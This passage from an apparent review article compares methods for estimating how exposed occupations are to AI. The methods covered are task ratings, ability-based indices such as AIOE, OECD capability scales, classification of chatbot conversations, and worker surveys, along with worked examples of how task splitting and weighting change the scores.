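In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two language models rate how much of each O*NET task a worker could hand over to an AI agent and separately record four barriers: physical presence, legal accountability, personal trust, and access to systems or places. They estimate that workers could hand over at least part of the work in tasks that make up 35.2 percent of working time worldwide, but all of it in tasks that make up only 2.5 percent. Their occupation scores still correlate at 0.93 with those of Eloundou and colleagues. Asking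 about delegation therefore changes the estimate of how much work AI could take over far more than it changes which occupations score highest.

The hardest thing to judge from a task statement is how long each step takes. Construction managers, for example, inspect projects to check that they comply with building codes. Suppose one inspection takes an hour, 40 minutes on site and 20 writing the report. Even if AI wrote the report instantly, it would save only a third of the time, so the task would belong in E0. If the site visit took 25 minutes and the report 35, AI could save 58 percent of the time, and the same task would belong in E1. O*NET records how often workers do a task but not how long its steps take, so the rater has to guess.

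Mouchel and colleagues' rule about the most time-consuming steps keeps a short writing step from determining the label, but the model still has to estimate the times. The rule also produces low scores for work where people already use AI. Of the 1,288 tasks in their sample that people do with Claude, the fitted version put 304 in E0. Most of the 304 include some drafting or record-keeping, such as nurses documenting a patient's medical history. People may find AI useful for such a task even if it does not halve the total time.

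Tasks that involve other people are particularly hard to rate from a single sentence. Eloundou and colleagues report that both people and GPT-4 had trouble rating meetings and negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits before AI could save time. Their instructions put negotiating a contract in E2 because each party could write down its position for a model to reconcile. In the new ratings, the compensation and benefits managers' task "Negotiate bargaining agreements" moved from E2 to E0. The statement doesn't show how much of that work is preparation, which AI could speed up, and how much is talks between the two sides.

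Giving raters more information lowered their scores, but the evidence that it made them more accurate is mixed. The simple average score per task fell from 0.465 to 0.311, and exposure scores by occupation matched Claude use more closely (a correlation of 0.66 instead of 0.60). The models became no better at telling which individual tasks people do with Claude, and slightly worse at separating physical tasks from others. Mouchel and colleagues added the passages, the survey results and the step-by-step instructions together, so we can't tell from their experiment which of these lowered the scores.

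## Rating the abilities and skills a job requires

A task statement often leaves out where the work happens, who is responsible for the result and how long each step takes. Some researchers avoid this problem by rating the abilities a job requires, such as understanding speech or reasoning from rules, and assessing how close AI comes to matching each one.

### Ten AI applications and 52 abilities

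Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) built the best-known measure of this kind, the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE), in *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*. They took ten AI applications, including image recognition, speech recognition, translation and language modelling, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. According to Putka and colleagues, online respondents then answered yes or no to whether each application is related to each of O*NET's 52 abilities, a total of 520 pairs.

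If r is the average answer for one pair, between 0 and 1, the exposure of an ability is the sum over the ten applications:

A = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀

The score of an occupation is a weighted average of these 52 sums:

AIOE = (A₁p₁m₁ + … + A₅₂p₅₂m₅₂) / (p₁m₁ + … + p₅₂m₅₂)

Here p is the prevalence of an ability in the occupation and m is its importance, both from O*NET. Every occupation uses the same 52 values of A, so only the weights differ between, for example, a surgeon and a dancer.

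Felten and colleagues illustrate this with surgeons and meat slaughterers. Both need steady, skilful hands, but surgeons score much higher because their work also requires a lot of reasoning. Suppose respondents linked reasoning to six AI applications and dexterity to two. If a slaughterer's weights are 2 for reasoning and 10 for dexterity, the score is (12 + 20) / 12, or about 2.7. A surgeon with a weight of 10 on each gets (60 + 20) / 20, or 4. The extra weight on reasoning raises the surgeon's score, even though AI is no closer to making the incision.

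A score of 4 means that respondents linked the surgeon's average ability to about four of the ten applications, not that AI could do 40 percent of a surgeon's work. If the list had contained twenty applications, every score would probably have been higher, with no change in AI or in surgery. Felten and colleagues therefore present AIOE as a measure of relative exposure, and the published scores are centred on zero. These scores can rank occupations, but a score of 1 does not mean twice as much exposure as a score of 0.5.

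Converting exposure scores into a share of jobs requires a cut-off. The OECD counted job vacancies as highly exposed if their occupation scored at least one standard deviation above the average, and almost a third of vacancies in some countries qualified. If scores follow a bell curve, about 16 percent of occupations lie above that cut-off however capable AI is. The OECD's figure therefore reflects which occupations are hiring, and is a poor guide to how much of their work AI could do.

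Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries rank highest on AIOE, and dancers, painters and fitness instructors are among the lowest. *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023) added a measure of complementarity to separate jobs that AI would assist from those it might replace.

After the release of ChatGPT, Felten and colleagues produced versions of their measure for particular kinds of AI. The method makes this easy, because they can keep the respondents' answers about one application, such as language modelling, and drop the other nine. *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023) ranks telemarketers and university teachers of literature, languages and history among the most exposed occupations. *Occupational Heterogeneity in Exposure to Generative AI* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) also covers image generation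 and concludes that highly educated, highly paid office workers may be the most exposed.

### Matching 13,000 tools to skills

*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) starts from products instead of broad applications. It catalogues more than 13,000 AI tools, many of them connectors that let a language model operate other software. A language model read each tool's description and inferred which skills the tool could perform. The researchers gave the model 600 occupations with human-labelled tasks as examples, kept 300 others to check its answers, and reviewed its matches by hand. A skill counts as automatable if a language model can use existing tools to do relevant tasks.

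The index weights each skill in an occupation by its importance, prevalence and how automatable it is, then uses employment and pay to convert the result into wages. If an occupation's workers earn $10 billion a year and AI tools overlap with 12 percent of its weighted skills, the occupation contributes $1.2 billion. For computing and technology occupations, the overlap is 2.2 percent of all American wages, or about $211 billion. Extending the method to administrative, financial and professional work gives 11.7 percent, or about $1.2 trillion. Chopra and colleagues leave out robots and say that the index does not predict job losses or how fast firms will adopt AI.

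They present the 2.2 percent as the visible tip of the iceberg, where people already use AI, and the 11.7 percent as what lies beneath. But they calculate both figures from tools and skills, not from how much people use AI. The fivefold gap is therefore a difference between two sets of occupations, and does not show that AI could do five times as much work as it does now.

Chopra and colleagues tested the index in two ways. First, they found that 85 percent of common career moves are between occupations that their skill profiles rate as very similar. This is good evidence that the profiles describe jobs sensibly, but it doesn't show whether the tools work. Second, they sorted states into three groups by the technology-only index and again by use of Anthropic's Claude, and 69 percent of states fell into the same group both times. With 13 states in each of the outer groups, chance alone would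 match about 37 percent, so the agreement is real, but it applies only to the 2.2 percent figure. They did not compare the 11.7 percent figure with data on AI use.

It is also unclear whether 11.7 percent is too high or too low. Chopra and colleagues call it an upper bound in one respect, because they assume that a skill AI shows in one occupation carries over to others. They call it conservative in another, because they count tools already on the market rather than what the strongest models can do. They did not measure how well each tool performs the skills matched to it. Putka and colleagues raise the more basic problem that the index credits its more than 32,000 skills to O*NET and a census survey, but neither source has a skill list that detailed.

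### Skills named in job advertisements

Job advertisements provide another list of skills, much more specific than the 35 in O*NET. The simplest index built from them, by Alekseeva and colleagues (2021), is the share of an occupation's advertisements that ask for at least one of 71 AI skills, such as machine learning or computer vision. Such an index measures demand for people who can build or use AI, which is closer to adoption than to exposure. If a hospital buys software that reads scans, its advertisements for radiologists may not mention AI.

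Sigelman and colleagues (2026) used job advertisements to measure exposure itself. They extracted skills from millions of postings over five years and had several language models score each skill, within each occupation, on how far AI could replace or enhance it, as two separate scores. Putka and colleagues note that Sigelman and colleagues did not specify how they combined the skill scores into an occupation score. The method matters because an average over all the skills employers mention could differ widely from an average over the few they mention most.

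Advertisements have two advantages over O*NET. Employers post new ones all the time, and the advertisements can show how requirements differ between employers for the same job title. But Putka and colleagues argue that employers write them partly as marketing, with no common standard for how fully they describe the work. They also found no clear study of the quality of advertisements in the past seven years. An employer may not mention that a paralegal must keep three lawyers informed because it seems obvious, while "excellent communication skills" may appear in an advertisement for almost any office job.

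### Comparing AI with the level a job requires

AIOE records whether AI is related to an ability, but not whether AI is good enough at it for a particular job. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (OECD, 2025) presents nine scales that make this comparison possible. Six cover language, dealing with people, and kinds of thinking such as creativity and problem solving. The other three cover vision, the manipulation of objects, and robotics. Each scale has five levels, with the capabilities hardest for AI at the top. Thirty-two experts wrote the technical chapters and another 25 reviewed them. The OECD released the scales as a trial version.

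The OECD suggests linking the scales to jobs by using O*NET to judge what level either a whole occupation or an individual task requires on each scale. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) used whole occupations and calculated an AI Capability Gap index, in which a smaller gap means higher exposure.

Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative support has the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales. Production and food preparation would be surprising under AIOE, which ranks physical work near the bottom. A hypothetical kitchen assistant and lawyer show how the two measures can differ. Suppose AI is at level 3 in language and level 2 in manipulation, and respondents linked language to six AI applications and manipulation to two.

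| | Kitchen assistant | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Language level the job requires | 1 | 5 |
| Manipulation level the job requires | 3 | 1 |
| Total gap between the job and AI | 1 | 2 |
| Average exposure, weighted by required level | 3.0 | 5.3 |

The kitchen assistant is more exposed by the gap measure, because the job requires little language ability and AI is only one level short in manipulation. The lawyer is more exposed by the weighted average, because most of what the job requires is related to AI. Both calculations use the same requirements, but a high requirement lowers the worker's exposure in the gap measure, while in the weighted average it adds weight to an ability that AI is associated with.

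A total gap can be small even when a machine lacks an ability the job depends on. The kitchen assistant's gap is small, but it lies entirely in handling things, and a machine that cannot pick up a pan may be useless in the kitchen. The OECD also reports which kind of AI each occupation is most exposed to, which helps to distinguish a clerk whose work is close to what current language models can do from a machine operator whose work would take a better robot to automate.

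### What the approach makes easier

The same set of abilities applies to every occupation, so researchers need far fewer judgements. The AIOE survey covered 520 pairs of applications and abilities, whereas rating tasks means judging almost 19,000 statements. Rating abilities also lets people with different expertise make separate judgements. Putka and colleagues observe that people who know a job well may not know what AI can do, and vice versa. Someone who rates a task needs both kinds of knowledge, but a survey respondent only has to relate an application to an ability, and O*NET's analysts separately rate what the occupation requires.

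The other main argument concerns updating. The OECD reasons that human abilities change little over time, so they provide a stable scale for measuring AI systems, which change quickly. The ratings still need regular revision, as AI has improved greatly since the OECD finalised its own in November 2024.

Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026), in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*, update exposure without new surveys or expert panels. They collected results on 383 AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of models, and averaged the leading companies' best scores for each year from 2023 to 2025. They then matched each benchmark's description to O*NET's abilities, skills and areas of knowledge, using software that compares the meaning of texts. When models do better on a test, the exposure of the matching abilities rises. The matching is the weak point, because a test's description can resemble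 an ability even when the test covers only a narrow part of it.

Cantarella and colleagues also found that, between 2011 and 2025, O*NET's required levels tended to rise for the abilities, skills and knowledge most exposed to AI within an occupation, while the more exposed occupations came to require a narrower range of them overall. These are associations, and O*NET's own updates may account for some of the change.

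### Where abilities and work come apart

A model can have an ability that a task requires and still be unable to perform the task. A model that understands speech can follow an interview with a witness, but someone still has to find the witness, know the case and decide what to ask next. Ability scores can therefore overestimate how far a job can be automated. They can also underestimate it, because engineers may reorganise the work so that it no longer needs the ability, as they did with street lighting.

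Two jobs can also need similar abilities for different work. Accountants are in the 99th percentile of AIOE and mathematical technicians in the 68th, although Felten and colleagues say that the two need similar levels of cognitive ability. The gap comes from the non-cognitive abilities, of which 90.6 percent are sensory for accountants and 52.6 percent for technicians. Respondents linked sensory abilities, such as those used in seeing and hearing, to AI more often than physical ones. Felten and colleagues offer the gap as a sign that the index works. But it means that accountants rank 31 percentiles higher because of the mix of sensory and physical abilities the two jobs require, not because auditing accounts is easier for AI than applying formulas.

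The most serious omission for work with other people is that O*NET's list of 52 abilities includes no social ones. It covers only cognitive, psychomotor, physical and sensory abilities. O*NET's list of 35 skills does include six social skills: social perceptiveness, coordination, persuasion, negotiation, instructing and service orientation. Frey and Osborne drew three of their nine variables from these six, but an index built only on abilities leaves them all out.

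This omission probably raises the exposure of jobs that involve a lot of contact with people. When a ward manager persuades two nurses to swap shifts, the ability list covers the oral expression and clear speech, which sound like things language and speech models do, but not knowing which nurse to ask first. Adding the skill list would help, but O*NET's coordination rating is a single number for how important or advanced the skill is in an occupation, and does not describe what people have to coordinate.

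### Do these scores measure AI or cognitive work?

In *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, Rai (2026) argues that AIOE and the GPT-4 task ratings of Eloundou and colleagues largely reflect how cognitive a job is. Across 773 occupations, AIOE correlates at 0.85 with an index of cognitive ability and −0.91 with an index of manual ability, while the GPT-4 ratings correlate at 0.70 and −0.83. Neither score is closely related to how routine the work is. Rai also found that the separate AI applications behind AIOE vary almost in step, with a single factor accounting for about 88 percent of their variation.

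If that is right, updating AIOE is easy but may achieve little. When nearly all ten applications rank occupations in the same order, replacing them with language modelling alone moves some occupations, such as telemarketers, but doesn't change the overall order much.

The correlations are less damaging than they look, for two reasons. First, AIOE is a weighted average of O*NET's ability ratings, so if Rai's cognitive index uses the same ratings, some of the 0.85 correlation comes from that overlap. The 0.70 correlation for the GPT-4 ratings is better evidence, because GPT-4 rated task statements. Second, current AI systems mostly do cognitive work, so an accurate measure of exposure should also be strongly correlated with cognitive content.

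A better test is whether a score distinguishes one cognitive task from another. Rai's criticism has some support here, since Mouchel and colleagues found that the 2023 ratings were little better than chance at identifying which exposed tasks people do with Claude.

Rai attributes the problem to building the scores from people's or models' judgements. Webb's patent-based score, which uses no such judgements, has a correlation of only 0.13 with cognitive content. But judgement does not have to produce this result. The newer ratings by Mouchel and colleagues also come from models, and they did better than the 2023 ratings within the exposed classes. The OECD's capability scales depend on expert judgement too, and they place production and food preparation close to current AI. Webb's low correlation also does not show that patents measure exposure well, and Rai acknowledges that nobody has tested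 whether they do.

The criticism matters most when researchers use a score to explain pay or hiring. Occupations that score higher on AIOE or the GPT-4 ratings pay more, but the relationship reverses once Rai controls for cognitive content. Some researchers had found that wages in more and less exposed occupations began to diverge before ChatGPT, and that divergence almost disappears under the same control. Because AIOE has a correlation of 0.85 with cognitive content, only about 28 percent of its variation is independent, so the exact size of the reversed effect is uncertain. Even so, the reversal shows that a wage gap between high-scoring and low-scoring occupations may have nothing to do with AI.

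Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, found a similar problem with working conditions. Across 754 occupations, those with higher exposure involve less dull, dirty or dangerous work. The relationship shrinks considerably after adjusting for physical demands, required preparation and pay. It remains for AIOE but is no longer distinguishable from zero for the language-model ratings.

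## Rating shared work activities and sorting AI conversations into them

A researcher can rate O*NET's work activities, which many occupations share, instead of tasks or abilities. "Prepare research reports" is one such activity. Companies that run chatbots have also begun to sort their users' conversations into O*NET's activities or tasks to find out which kinds of work people do with AI.

### One rating for many occupations

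In *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations and the Economy?*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) had people on a crowdsourcing site rate how well the 2,069 detailed activities then in O*NET suit machine learning. For each activity, the raters marked from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with 23 statements about what makes work suitable, for example that a computer can measure both the actions and the results well enough to learn how one leads to the other. O*NET links every task to one or more activities, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could apply the activity scores to 18,156 tasks and average those for each occupation.

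Rating activities instead of tasks cut the number of answers in a full set from about 418,000 to about 48,000. It also makes occupations easier to compare, because two jobs that share an activity get the same score for it.

Occupation scores are very close together. Activity scores range from 2.38 to 4.48, but occupation scores range only from 2.78 (massage therapists) to 3.90 (concierges and mechanical drafters), and the middle half fall between 3.40 and 3.50. Averaging accounts for most of this narrowing. Task scores have a standard deviation of 0.31, so if each occupation consisted of 20 random tasks, the occupation averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.07. The actual figure is 0.11, so tasks suited to machine learning cluster only weakly in particular occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that machine learning would lead firms to reorganise jobs far more often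 than to automate them fully.

However, the method itself may hide some differences between occupations. Each activity has one score, so an activity that is much harder for a machine in a hospital than in a bank is scored the same for occupations in both. Half of all occupations fall within a tenth of a point of each other, so small errors of this kind could move an occupation far up or down the ranking.

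Brynjolfsson and colleagues contrast their findings with a 2017 estimate by the McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm, that existing technology could automate about half of the activities people perform at work. This estimate counts activities, so it is not directly comparable to Frey and Osborne's 47 percent, which counts jobs. If machines could do exactly half of the activities in every occupation, the McKinsey figure would be 50 percent, but no job would be fully automatable.

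Kochhar (2023), a Pew Research Center study that Putka and colleagues reviewed, sorted the 41 generalized activities at O*NET's broadest level into three exposure groups of 16, 16 and 9. This required only 41 judgements, but every occupation has the same 41 activities, so exposure can differ between occupations only because the activities differ in importance. For example, the group chosen for "Getting Information" affects the results for detectives, pharmacists and travel agents alike.

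At the intermediate level, the number of workers affected by a single rating varies widely. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that 43 percent of American workers are in occupations that include "Direct organizational operations, activities, or procedures", but only 2.4 percent are in occupations that include "Edit written materials or documents". A mistake in rating the first activity would affect about 18 times as many workers as a mistake in rating the second.

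### Sorting Copilot conversations into activities

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) replaced ratings with evidence from 200,000 US conversations with Microsoft's free chatbot, Bing Copilot, from January to September 2024. Half were a random sample, and half were conversations the user had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

They sorted these conversations into O*NET's 332 intermediate activities. Each O*NET task statement belongs to one occupation, so a conversation matched to it provides no evidence about other occupations in which people do the same thing. Intermediate activities are shared across occupations but are still specific enough to describe a piece of work.

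Tomlinson and colleagues also separated what the user wants from what the AI does. When someone asks for help with a faulty computer, the user's activity is resolving computer problems, while the AI's activity is advising others on technology. A language model, GPT-4o, summarised both sides of each conversation and then checked each side against all 332 activities. On average, a conversation matched about three activities on the user's side and six on the AI's. In 40 percent of conversations, the two sides had no activity in common.

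Even people disagree about which activities match a conversation. Three researchers who labelled the same conversations agreed with one another at about 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and the model agreed with them at about 0.40. Tomlinson and colleagues attribute the disagreement to unclear boundaries between activities, which often leave no single right answer.

The score for an occupation, which they call AI applicability, is a sum over its activities:

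A = u₁c₁m₁w₁ + u₂c₂m₂w₂ + … + uₙcₙmₙwₙ

Here u is 1 if an activity makes up at least 0.05 percent of Copilot use and 0 otherwise. The completion rate, c, is the share of the activity's conversations in which the AI finished the user's task, as judged by another model. The scope, m, is the share in which the AI showed that it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. The weight, w, reflects how important the activity is in that occupation. An activity with a completion rate of 0.8, a scope of 0.5 and a weight of 0.2 adds 0.08 to the score if it makes up 0.05 percent of use, but nothing if it makes up 0.04 percent.

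Tomlinson and colleagues calculate this separately for user goals and AI actions and average the two. For AI actions, they had to correct the activity scores using task statements, because an activity such as "Provide general assistance" covers both physical and nonphysical tasks. They had a model label all 18,796 task statements by whether the worker must touch or move something, then removed the weight of the physical ones.

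The 0.05 percent cut-off strongly affects how much of people's work appears in the data. Tomlinson and colleagues show that almost no workers have at least half of their work in the data if an activity needs 1 percent of use to count, while almost all do if it needs 0.01 percent. The ranking of occupations barely changes with the cut-off, so they recommend using the scores to compare occupations and not to state what share of work AI can do.

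Media and communication workers rank highest among the occupational groups, at 0.38, and most office and sales groups are also near the top. The scores have a correlation of 0.73 with the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues but only 0.13 with wages. The wage correlation is low partly because Tomlinson and colleagues give more weight to larger occupations, including modestly paid ones such as sales and office work.

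Some results look wrong. Legal support workers, a group that includes paralegals, score 0.06, the same as agricultural workers, but Mouchel and colleagues' fitted index puts paralegals among the more exposed occupations. Legal activities probably fell below the cut-off because few people used a free consumer chatbot for legal work in 2024. In Bick and colleagues' later survey, about half of the workers who research laws and precedents said they used generative AI for that research.

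The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics now draws on Tomlinson and colleagues' scores for its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which accompany its employment projections for 2025 to 2035. According to TechInformed, the bureau cautions that the categories do not distinguish automation from assistance and do not forecast employment or adoption.

### Anthropic's formula

Anthropic sorts conversations into task statements. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), its researchers Handa, Tamkin and colleagues matched each conversation with Claude to a single task. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, turned such records into a measure they call observed exposure. Mouchel and colleagues give the formula for the score of one task, which in simpler notation is:

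r = u × f × h

The first term, u, is 1 if the records contain at least 100 work-related uses of Claude for the task, about 0.0025 percent of the total. The second, f, is 1 if Eloundou and colleagues rated the task at least 0.5 in 2023, which covers every class except E0. If a task fails either test, its score is 0. The last term, h, runs from 0.5 to 1 and is higher when people hand the task to Claude than when they use Claude as an aid. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the estimated time each task takes.

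Suppose two of the hypothetical paralegal's tasks pass both tests: summarising documents (10 hours a week, with h at 0.9) and drafting filings (8 hours, with h at 0.6). Searching the database (6 hours) passes the feasibility test but has only 60 uses, too few to pass the usage test, and filing papers in person (4 hours) fails the feasibility test. The score is (9 + 4.8) / 28, or about 0.49. If 40 more people had asked Claude to help search a database, and h for that task were also 0.6, the score would be about 0.62, even though the paralegal's job would be the same.

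| | Tomlinson and colleagues | Massenkoff and McCrory |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 332 intermediate activities | Task statements |
| Matches per conversation | Every activity that fits | One task |
| Minimum share of use | 0.05% | About 0.0025% |
| Evidence that AI can do the work | Completion and scope in the conversations | The 2023 ratings |
| Assistance and automation | Separate scores for user goals and AI actions | Automated use counts for more |
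| Weights | Importance and relevance of tasks | Estimated time |

Anthropic's minimum share of use is a twentieth of Microsoft's, but it applies to tasks, which are much narrower than Microsoft's activities. If people spread their use evenly, each of the 332 activities would receive about 0.3 percent of it and each task about 0.005 percent. Microsoft's minimum is a sixth of an even share and Anthropic's is about half, so it is probably harder for a task to qualify than for an activity.

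The feasibility rule may filter out conversations that the software matched to the wrong task. But it also discards real use wherever the 2023 raters underestimated AI, and such cases should become more common as models improve. The rule makes Anthropic's measure a poor independent check on the 2023 ratings too, because the formula guarantees that the two agree on every E0 task.

### Asking workers what they use AI for

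Conversation records contain nothing about people who do not use AI. Bick and colleagues therefore added questions about tasks to the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of American adults aged 18 to 64. According to an Equitable Growth summary, nearly 14,000 workers answered them in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026.

The survey asks for the respondent's occupation. It then lists the ten detailed activities that O*NET's ratings suggest are most important in that occupation and asks which ones the person does. People who use generative AI at work also mark the activities it regularly helps them with. The adoption rate for an activity is the share of workers doing it who use AI for it.

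By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Across the four survey waves, more than 80 percent of occupations had an adoption rate above 20 percent. Adoption was much lower for detailed activities. Fewer than 3 percent had a rate above 50 percent, and none exceeded 70 percent. The highest rates were for reading documents for technical information (61.3 percent) and preparing research reports (60.7 percent). No respondents reported using AI to drive trucks to work sites or collect specimens from patients.

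Bick and colleagues then measured the share of variation in adoption that the best-known exposure scores explain. The right-hand column covers intermediate activities and is available only for scores that rate tasks.

| Exposure score | Variation explained across occupations | Variation explained across activities |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues, AIOE | 52.9% | n/a |
| Eloundou and colleagues, ζ | 49.6% | 43.9% |
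| Eloundou and colleagues, β | 40.2% | 33.8% |
| Webb, patents | 22.8% | n/a |
| Eloundou and colleagues, α | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 0.6% | n/a |

AIOE, which rates abilities, and ζ, which gives full credit for tools that nobody had built in 2023, predict best. The α score, which counts only what a chatbot could do by itself, predicts almost nothing. Companies have since built many of those tools, which may explain why ζ does better. Alternatively, AIOE and ζ may both be high for desk jobs, where people use AI most, but differ little among those jobs. The low figure for Brynjolfsson and colleagues is less surprising, since they rated the machine learning of 2018 and their scores hardly differ between occupations.

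Even the best scores are weak predictors of whether an individual worker uses AI. Occupation explains only about 18 percent of the variation in individual use, and AIOE explains about 9 percent. Among people who do the same detailed activity, some consistently use AI and others consistently do not. The activity alone explains 11 percent of the variation in use, and adding the worker's identity raises this to 44 percent. Age, education, sex and race account for very little of the difference between workers. Bick and colleagues find that workers who were already using AI six months earlier use it for more activities. People may learn on one task and then try others, though keen users may also have started sooner.

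Adoption also differs from exposure in particular jobs. Given their ζ scores, one would expect 61 percent of medical secretaries and 54 percent of receptionists to use AI, but only 16.8 and 7.6 percent do. Among special education teachers, 70.9 percent use it, far above the expected 38.6 percent. Bick and colleagues suggest that rules on confidential records limit clerks' use of AI, while people with more freedom in how they work find more uses for it. They could not test this directly.

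Individual figures need some caution because the published rates include occupations with as few as 20 respondents, where an adoption rate of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 21 points. The survey also counts someone who asks a chatbot one question a week the same as someone who uses it all day, and it misses AI that people do not notice, such as writing suggestions built into other software. Respondents can report AI use only for the ten activities on their list, so the survey covers coordination only where O*NET names it, as in "Collaborate with others to determine design specifications or details", which has a rate of 54.8 percent.

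### Why conversations pile up in generic activities

Bick and colleagues compared their survey with records from Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT, all converted to intermediate activities. They calculated what share of all AI use falls under each activity. The table shows the largest activity in each source, with the share of workers whose occupation includes it.

| Intermediate activity (name shortened) | Workers | Copilot | Claude | ChatGPT | Survey |
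|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directing operations | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| Designing computer systems | 11.5% | 0.1% | 16.7% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Gathering information | 6.6% | 23.2% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Editing documents | 2.4% | 1.6% | 3.7% | 15.1% | 0.1% |

In the chatbot records, the ten largest activities account for 46 to 61 percent of use, compared with 22 percent in the survey. The survey's activity shares correlate at only 0.34 with Claude's, 0.11 with ChatGPT's and 0.10 with Copilot's. The chatbots' shares also correlate weakly with one another, at 0.08 to 0.38.

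Some disagreement would remain even if everyone classified conversations perfectly. An activity's share of conversations depends on how many workers do it, what fraction of them use AI for it, and how many conversations each user has. If ten times as many people do one activity as another, and half of each group uses AI equally often, the first activity will have ten times as many conversations. The ChatGPT data is also measured in messages, unlike the other datasets, which are measured in conversations, so work that takes many exchanges makes up a larger share of the ChatGPT data.

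Bick and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the classification itself. Many O*NET activities describe the purpose of the work as well as the action. When an economics professor asks a chatbot to analyse data for a paper, the matching activity in O*NET's description of that job would be "Research topics in area of expertise". Software that does not know the user's occupation will probably choose an activity about analysing data, which O*NET does not list for economics professors. Conversations from many jobs therefore end up in a few activities with generic names. In the Copilot data, an ordinary shopper may also count as someone at work, because Tomlinson and colleagues' instructions match anyone who asks about a product to the activity of researching products.

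But the survey's results also depend on which activities it lists. It records almost no editing partly because editing is rarely among the ten activities it lists for an occupation, not because workers rarely ask AI to edit. When earlier waves asked about basic activities directly, writing was the most common use, as it is in ChatGPT's records. Bick and colleagues suggest that a taxonomy of basic activities may suit chatbot records better than O*NET does. The mismatch distorts results most when researchers assign conversations to occupations. If a teacher has Claude polish a letter to parents, the software may match the conversation to an editor's task, which raises the measured exposure of editors instead of teachers.

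Sorting activities into nine very broad groups solves part of the problem. The survey's correlation rises to 0.58 with ChatGPT and 0.56 with Claude, but only to 0.20 with Copilot. Knowing the user's job would address the cause more directly. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) combines classified messages with employees' job titles at firms that use ChatGPT.

### Who is on the platform

Even if every conversation were sorted correctly, the data would cover only people who use a particular chatbot. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compares the occupations in the records with those in the workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4 percent of American employment but account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of business conversations. Food preparation workers make up 8.8 percent of employment but account for 0.7 percent of conversations.

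Yin and Ogut measure this with a ratio for each occupation:

ψ = share of conversations / share of employment

Among Claude's consumers, ψ is about 9 for computer occupations and about 0.08 for food preparation. An exposure score built from conversations depends on both ψ and how useful AI is in the occupation, so an occupation can score highly because its members like Claude. More data from the same chatbot would make the score more precise but not more representative.

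Yin and Ogut built ten versions of an exposure score modelled on Massenkoff and McCrory's, changing only the source of the conversations. The score's estimated relationship with employment changed sign when they replaced Claude's consumer conversations with its business conversations, even though the company, classification method and task ratings were the same. They also considered a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund allocated according to the rankings. The platform-based ranking would send 39 percent of the money to occupations that do not count as exposed after an adjustment for the workforce.

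The adjustment divides each occupation's score by its ψ. This corrects for differences in chatbot use between occupations, but not for which workers within an occupation use the chatbot or which parts of their work they use it for. Bick and colleagues found that use varies widely among people doing the same activity, which suggests that the remaining bias could be large.

Conversation records also capture AI that assists workers better than AI that replaces them. A customer service agent who drafts replies with Claude appears in the records. If the firm later replaces the agent with an automated system from another company, those conversations stop, and the measured exposure of customer service may fall even though AI now does the work.

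## How splitting and weighting tasks changes the score

An occupation's exposure score depends on how the task list divides up the work as well as on how raters judge each part. The hypothetical paralegal's summarising and drafting each score 1, the database search 0.5 and filing papers 0, so with equal weights the four tasks average 0.625. If the list had split the same drafting work into three statements, one each for motions, contracts and letters, the score would be (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 6 = 0.75. If it had instead combined summarising and drafting in one statement, the score would be (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5.

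### Counting statements or counting hours

The size of the effect follows from a simple formula. Take an occupation with n equally weighted tasks and an average score of E. If the list replaces one task, with score s, by k statements that all have the same score s, the occupation's score changes by

(k − 1)(s − E) / (n + k − 1)

For drafting, the change in score is 2 × 0.375 / 6, or 0.125. Splitting a task raises the occupation's score if the task scores above the occupation's average and lowers it if the task scores below. Splitting the filing of papers into three statements, such as printing the copies, travelling to the courthouse and handing them to the clerk, would therefore lower the paralegal's score to 0.42.

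Weighting by hours removes this problem. The paralegal spends 28 hours a week on the listed tasks, so the score is (10 × 1 + 8 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 + 4 × 0) / 28 = 0.75. If the list splits drafting into three statements, they share its eight hours and the score stays the same. The equal-weight score with drafting split in three is also 0.75, but only by coincidence. The hours-weighted score still depends on how much credit the database search gets.

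| Task list and weights | No credit for the search | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Drafting split in three, equal weights | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Summarising and drafting merged, equal weights | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Filing papers split in three, equal weights | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Any of these lists, weighted by hours | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

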